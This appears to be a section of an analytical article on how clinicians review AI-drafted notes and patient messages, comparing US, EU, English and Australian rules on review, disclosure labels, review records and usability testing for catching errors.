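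Having clinicians record their judgment first has no obvious use when the AI summarizes records they have never read, because they have no judgment to record yet. It also protects only the information they enter. For example, comparing the AI's note with a clinician's list of medication changes won't reveal an invented symptom, and seeing no highlighted conflict could falsely reassure the clinician about the rest of the note.

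For patient messages, the equivalent would be to ask the doctor how urgent the message is before showing the draft reply. A doctor who had read only the patient's words might be more likely to recognise a possible blood clot than one who had also read a reassuring reply. But at five seconds each, asking about 1,000 messages would take 83 minutes, slightly more than the 78 minutes that drafts saved in the earlier calculation from NYU's figures. So the question would have to appear only for some messages, such as those that mention a new symptom, and the software would have to identify them without missing the dangerous ones.

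## What laws and official guidance require of the reviewer

Hospitals and vendors are mostly free to choose among these designs. Laws on clinical AI deal much more with who is responsible for the output than with the interface that displays it.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers AI-written messages to patients. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis. The US federal HTI-1 rule requires certified EHRs to provide information about their predictive tools, but a newer rule, HTI-5, ends that requirement on 28 December 2026. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table shows the rules as of early December.

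| Rule | Who must review | Label or notice | Record of review | Clinician's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Nobody, but review removes the duty to notify | For patients, on unreviewed messages | Not required | Not covered |
| SB 1188 | The practitioner using AI for diagnosis | For patients, about diagnostic use | Only what medical-record standards require | Not covered |
| Article 14 | People the hospital assigns to oversight | For the overseers, about the system's limits | Not required | Must allow effective oversight |
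| HTI-1 | Nobody | For EHR users, about the tool | Not required | Some rules on timing and configuration |

### Who has to review, and when

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) lets a clinic send an AI-written message that no one has reviewed, as long as it includes a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person. The law covers only messages about a patient's clinical information, so an appointment reminder needs neither the notice nor the instructions.

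The final text of the Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Pierce notes in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* that diagnostic use includes recommending a treatment based on the patient's records. The requirement may therefore not apply to a doctor whose AI scribe only writes down the conversation, though this is less clear if the scribe also proposes a diagnosis or plan.

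The bill was stricter when the Texas Legislature first considered it. It covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check the accuracy of the information before entering it in the patient's record. That could have affected default settings. A scribe like the one in Amsterdam, which puts its draft in the chart before the doctor reads it, might have broken the rule if an unsigned draft counts as part of the record. The final version requires review but doesn't specify that it must happen before the information is entered.

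Guidance in Australia and England specifically covers AI scribes. In 2025 the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advised clinicians to check a scribe's output for accuracy before it becomes part of the record. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, clinicians should likewise check the draft and correct it where necessary. Under both, clinicians should also tell patients that the tool is in use, but this disclosure applies to the whole visit and doesn't label individual sentences.

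None of these texts sets out how closely the reviewer should read the draft or what to compare it with. A doctor who checks every dose against the prescription and a doctor who skims the first paragraph could both say they had reviewed it.

### Labels for patients and labels for clinicians

Clinicians usually know that AI wrote a draft, so the label on their screen needs to show which parts may be wrong. Patients may not know that AI was involved, and a notice gives them a reason to question the message. California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75 specifies where this patient notice goes. In an audio message, for example, the patient must hear it at the start and end, and in a video it must stay on the screen throughout.

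Patients can catch some errors that clinicians can't, such as a chart that still lists a drug they stopped taking last month. But a patient who wrote to the clinic because they didn't know what their symptoms meant can't be expected to notice that a reassuring reply has missed the signs of a blood clot.

HTI-1 gave EHR users a label for predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available since January 2025. These attributes, often called a model card, include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed.

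A model card describes the tool in general and is the same for every patient, so it can't show a doctor which sepsis warnings are false. An "AI-generated" tag has the same limitation. At most, the card could help a doctor who has time to open it notice that the tool wasn't meant for a particular kind of patient.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and gave this as one reason for removing the requirement. ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA, which regulates medical devices, and for federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor these tools. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside the record fall outside the FDA's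 review.

ONC's evidence is a good reason not to rely on model cards at the bedside, but it does little to justify ending their production, because a card may be useful even if a hospital committee reads it only once, before the tool goes live. From 28 December hospitals will have to ask for the same information in their contracts, which is probably easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic.

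The final rule is milder than ONC's proposal of December 2025. The proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria, according to a count by the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. Both versions included changes to the model card requirements.

### What California's exemption rewards

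AB 3030 does not require the notice or the contact instructions for an AI-written message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill. UC San Diego's default line about AI therefore goes further than AB 3030 requires when a doctor has actually read the message.

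The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone review each message, but a careful review takes longer and brings no extra benefit under this law. The law does not define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. In Epic's inbox, the only evidence may be the click that sends the reply, which looks the same whether the doctor spent a minute on the draft or none.

Under California's AB 3030, an AI-drafted message that a doctor sends unread should carry a notice that AI generated it. Duane Morris, a law firm, notes that the law has no specific penalties and relies on existing disciplinary procedures, such as those of the state medical board. Boards often depend on complaints, but patients are less likely to complain when the notice is missing because they see an ordinary message from their doctor.

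There is still a good case for the exemption. Suppose 50 of the hypothetical clinic's 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch only a third of those errors, as in the MedStar simulation.

| Arrangement | Faulty messages sent | Correct messages carrying a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, no review | 50 | 950 |
| Review, no notice | 33 | 0 |
| Review and notice | 33 | 967 |

Even this poor review stops 17 faulty messages. For the notice alone to do as well, patients would have to recognise and question about a third of the serious errors, which seems unlikely when many of those errors are medical. If a clinic does only one, review is probably better for patients, and the exemption encourages clinics to choose it.

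Requiring both clinician review and a notice would add a little protection. If patients questioned one in ten of the remaining faulty messages, they would catch about three more. But 967 correct messages would also carry a warning, and patients would probably learn to ignore it, much as doctors learn to ignore drug alerts. Under the exemption, a notice means that no clinician has checked the message, provided clinics follow the law. If every AI-written message had one, patients couldn't tell which messages had been checked.

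The exemption also makes responsibility clear. A doctor who reviews and sends a reply has adopted it as their own advice, and an AI notice at the top could suggest that someone else is to blame for a mistake. This argument is strongest when the doctor had enough time to read the draft. If a clinic allows ten seconds per message, the exemption places responsibility on the person with the least control over the schedule.

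In Texas, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell the patient, whether or not they reviewed its output. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* describes a second law from the same legislative session that also requires disclosure. Clicking through a review therefore does not exempt a Texas doctor from disclosure, but the patient learns only that AI was involved, not whether anyone checked its output.

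The weak point in California's arrangement is the lack of evidence that review happened. Legislators could fix that without requiring a notice on every message. For example, they could grant the exemption only to clinics that audit a random sample of the messages they have sent. The audit would have to compare the messages with the patients' charts, because a log of clicks wouldn't show that anyone had reviewed the messages.

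### What a record of review can prove

None of the rules in the table requires better proof of review than a signature or a click. An EHR could record how long a draft was open, but a doctor can leave a draft open without reading it. It could also save the draft along with the final version, which would show what changed but not what the reviewer missed.

Such records can still be valuable. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the share to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained some of them through a lawsuit.

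These figures measure how often reviewers changed the outcome, so they are closer to an edit rate than a catch rate. They don't show how many of the AI's approvals were mistakes or whether the reviewers were right. But the review was more than a formality, because reviewers changed the outcome in more than half of the cases.

Recording doctors' reviews of AI output may also change how they review it. The chest X-ray experiment gave weak evidence that doctors are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement stays on file. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by using the logs to improve the software rather than to judge individuals.

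### Article 14 and the design of the screen

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only rule discussed here that names automation bias. It requires the developer to provide suitable interface tools so that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

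Awareness is a low standard, since a vendor might argue that a line saying "AI can make mistakes" meets it. Even long training did not protect the physicians in the first Lahore trial from wrong advice. The broader requirement of effective oversight could be stricter, but regulators would have to decide how to measure effectiveness, and the catch rate is an obvious candidate.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026 (Society for Computers and Law, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The Digital Omnibus amendments, which are now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

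The later date is likely to matter more in hospitals, because software that helps diagnose or treat patients is often a regulated medical device. A sepsis model could well be covered, but a scribe that only turns a conversation into a note may not count as high-risk, so Article 14 might not apply to one of the most common kinds of AI draft. The amendments also clarify how the Act fits with industry-specific rules, which may affect how it applies to medical devices.

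The American certification rules cover display more narrowly. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires decision support to appear while someone is using the software, and lets a limited set of users configure it according to their role. This gives the hospital some control over the settings but doesn't specify the default. The removals listed in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) concern model cards and risk management, not these provisions. None of the rules discussed here specifies whether a reply to a patient should start as an empty box or an AI draft.

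### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Most of these duties fall on the clinician, who has the best chance of correcting a given draft because they may be the only person in the clinic who knows what the patient said. But a clinician can't redesign the screen, and disciplining one doctor for missing an error does little to help the next. Most of the MedStar physicians missed the same errors, which suggests that warning individuals won't fix the problem.

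England places some of the duty on AI scribe suppliers and the NHS bodies that use their products. NHS England's guidance refers them to two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation using the product. Each organisation must identify hazards and document how it controls them. However, a supplier could list "the clinician reviews the note" as the control for a hazard such as a wrong dose in a signed note, without measuring how well that review works.

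In the United States, ONC's *Safety-enhanced design* (2024) requires developers to follow a user-centred design process for certain functions, including decision support, and to report usability test results. The 2020 edition sets a minimum of ten participants for each function. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed this requirement for removal, but Pennic reports that the final rule kept the usability baselines.

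These tests mainly show whether people can operate the software. Someone who quickly accepts a wrong recommendation might be recorded as completing the task successfully. The listed functions also leave out writing notes and answering patients' messages, the tasks in which clinicians see most AI drafts.

A regulator could extend the requirement to include testing whether clinicians catch planted errors. Suppose ten clinicians each review a set of drafts, four of which contain a serious error. Together they have 40 chances to catch one. If they catch 13, the true catch rate is probably between 20% and 48%. If they catch 27 with a different screen, it is probably between 52% and 80%. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if each clinician's four answers were independent. Ten participants would still be enough to reveal a very large difference between two screens,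 but not an improvement from 33% to 40%.

Vendors could reasonably object that their models change often and that a test takes time to organise, so developers could repeat the test only after a major change to the screen or the model. Clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long day. A vendor that chose its own planted errors could choose easy ones, so an independent body could supply the drafts. The test should also count correct sentences that clinicians wrongly changed, because otherwise a vendor could pass by making its users suspicious of everything.

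A vendor's test would still be weak evidence about a hospital where doctors have half as much time per draft. The hospital controls the workload, so it would need to repeat the test on a smaller scale with its own staff. The vendor, the hospital and the clinician would then each be responsible for what they can change.
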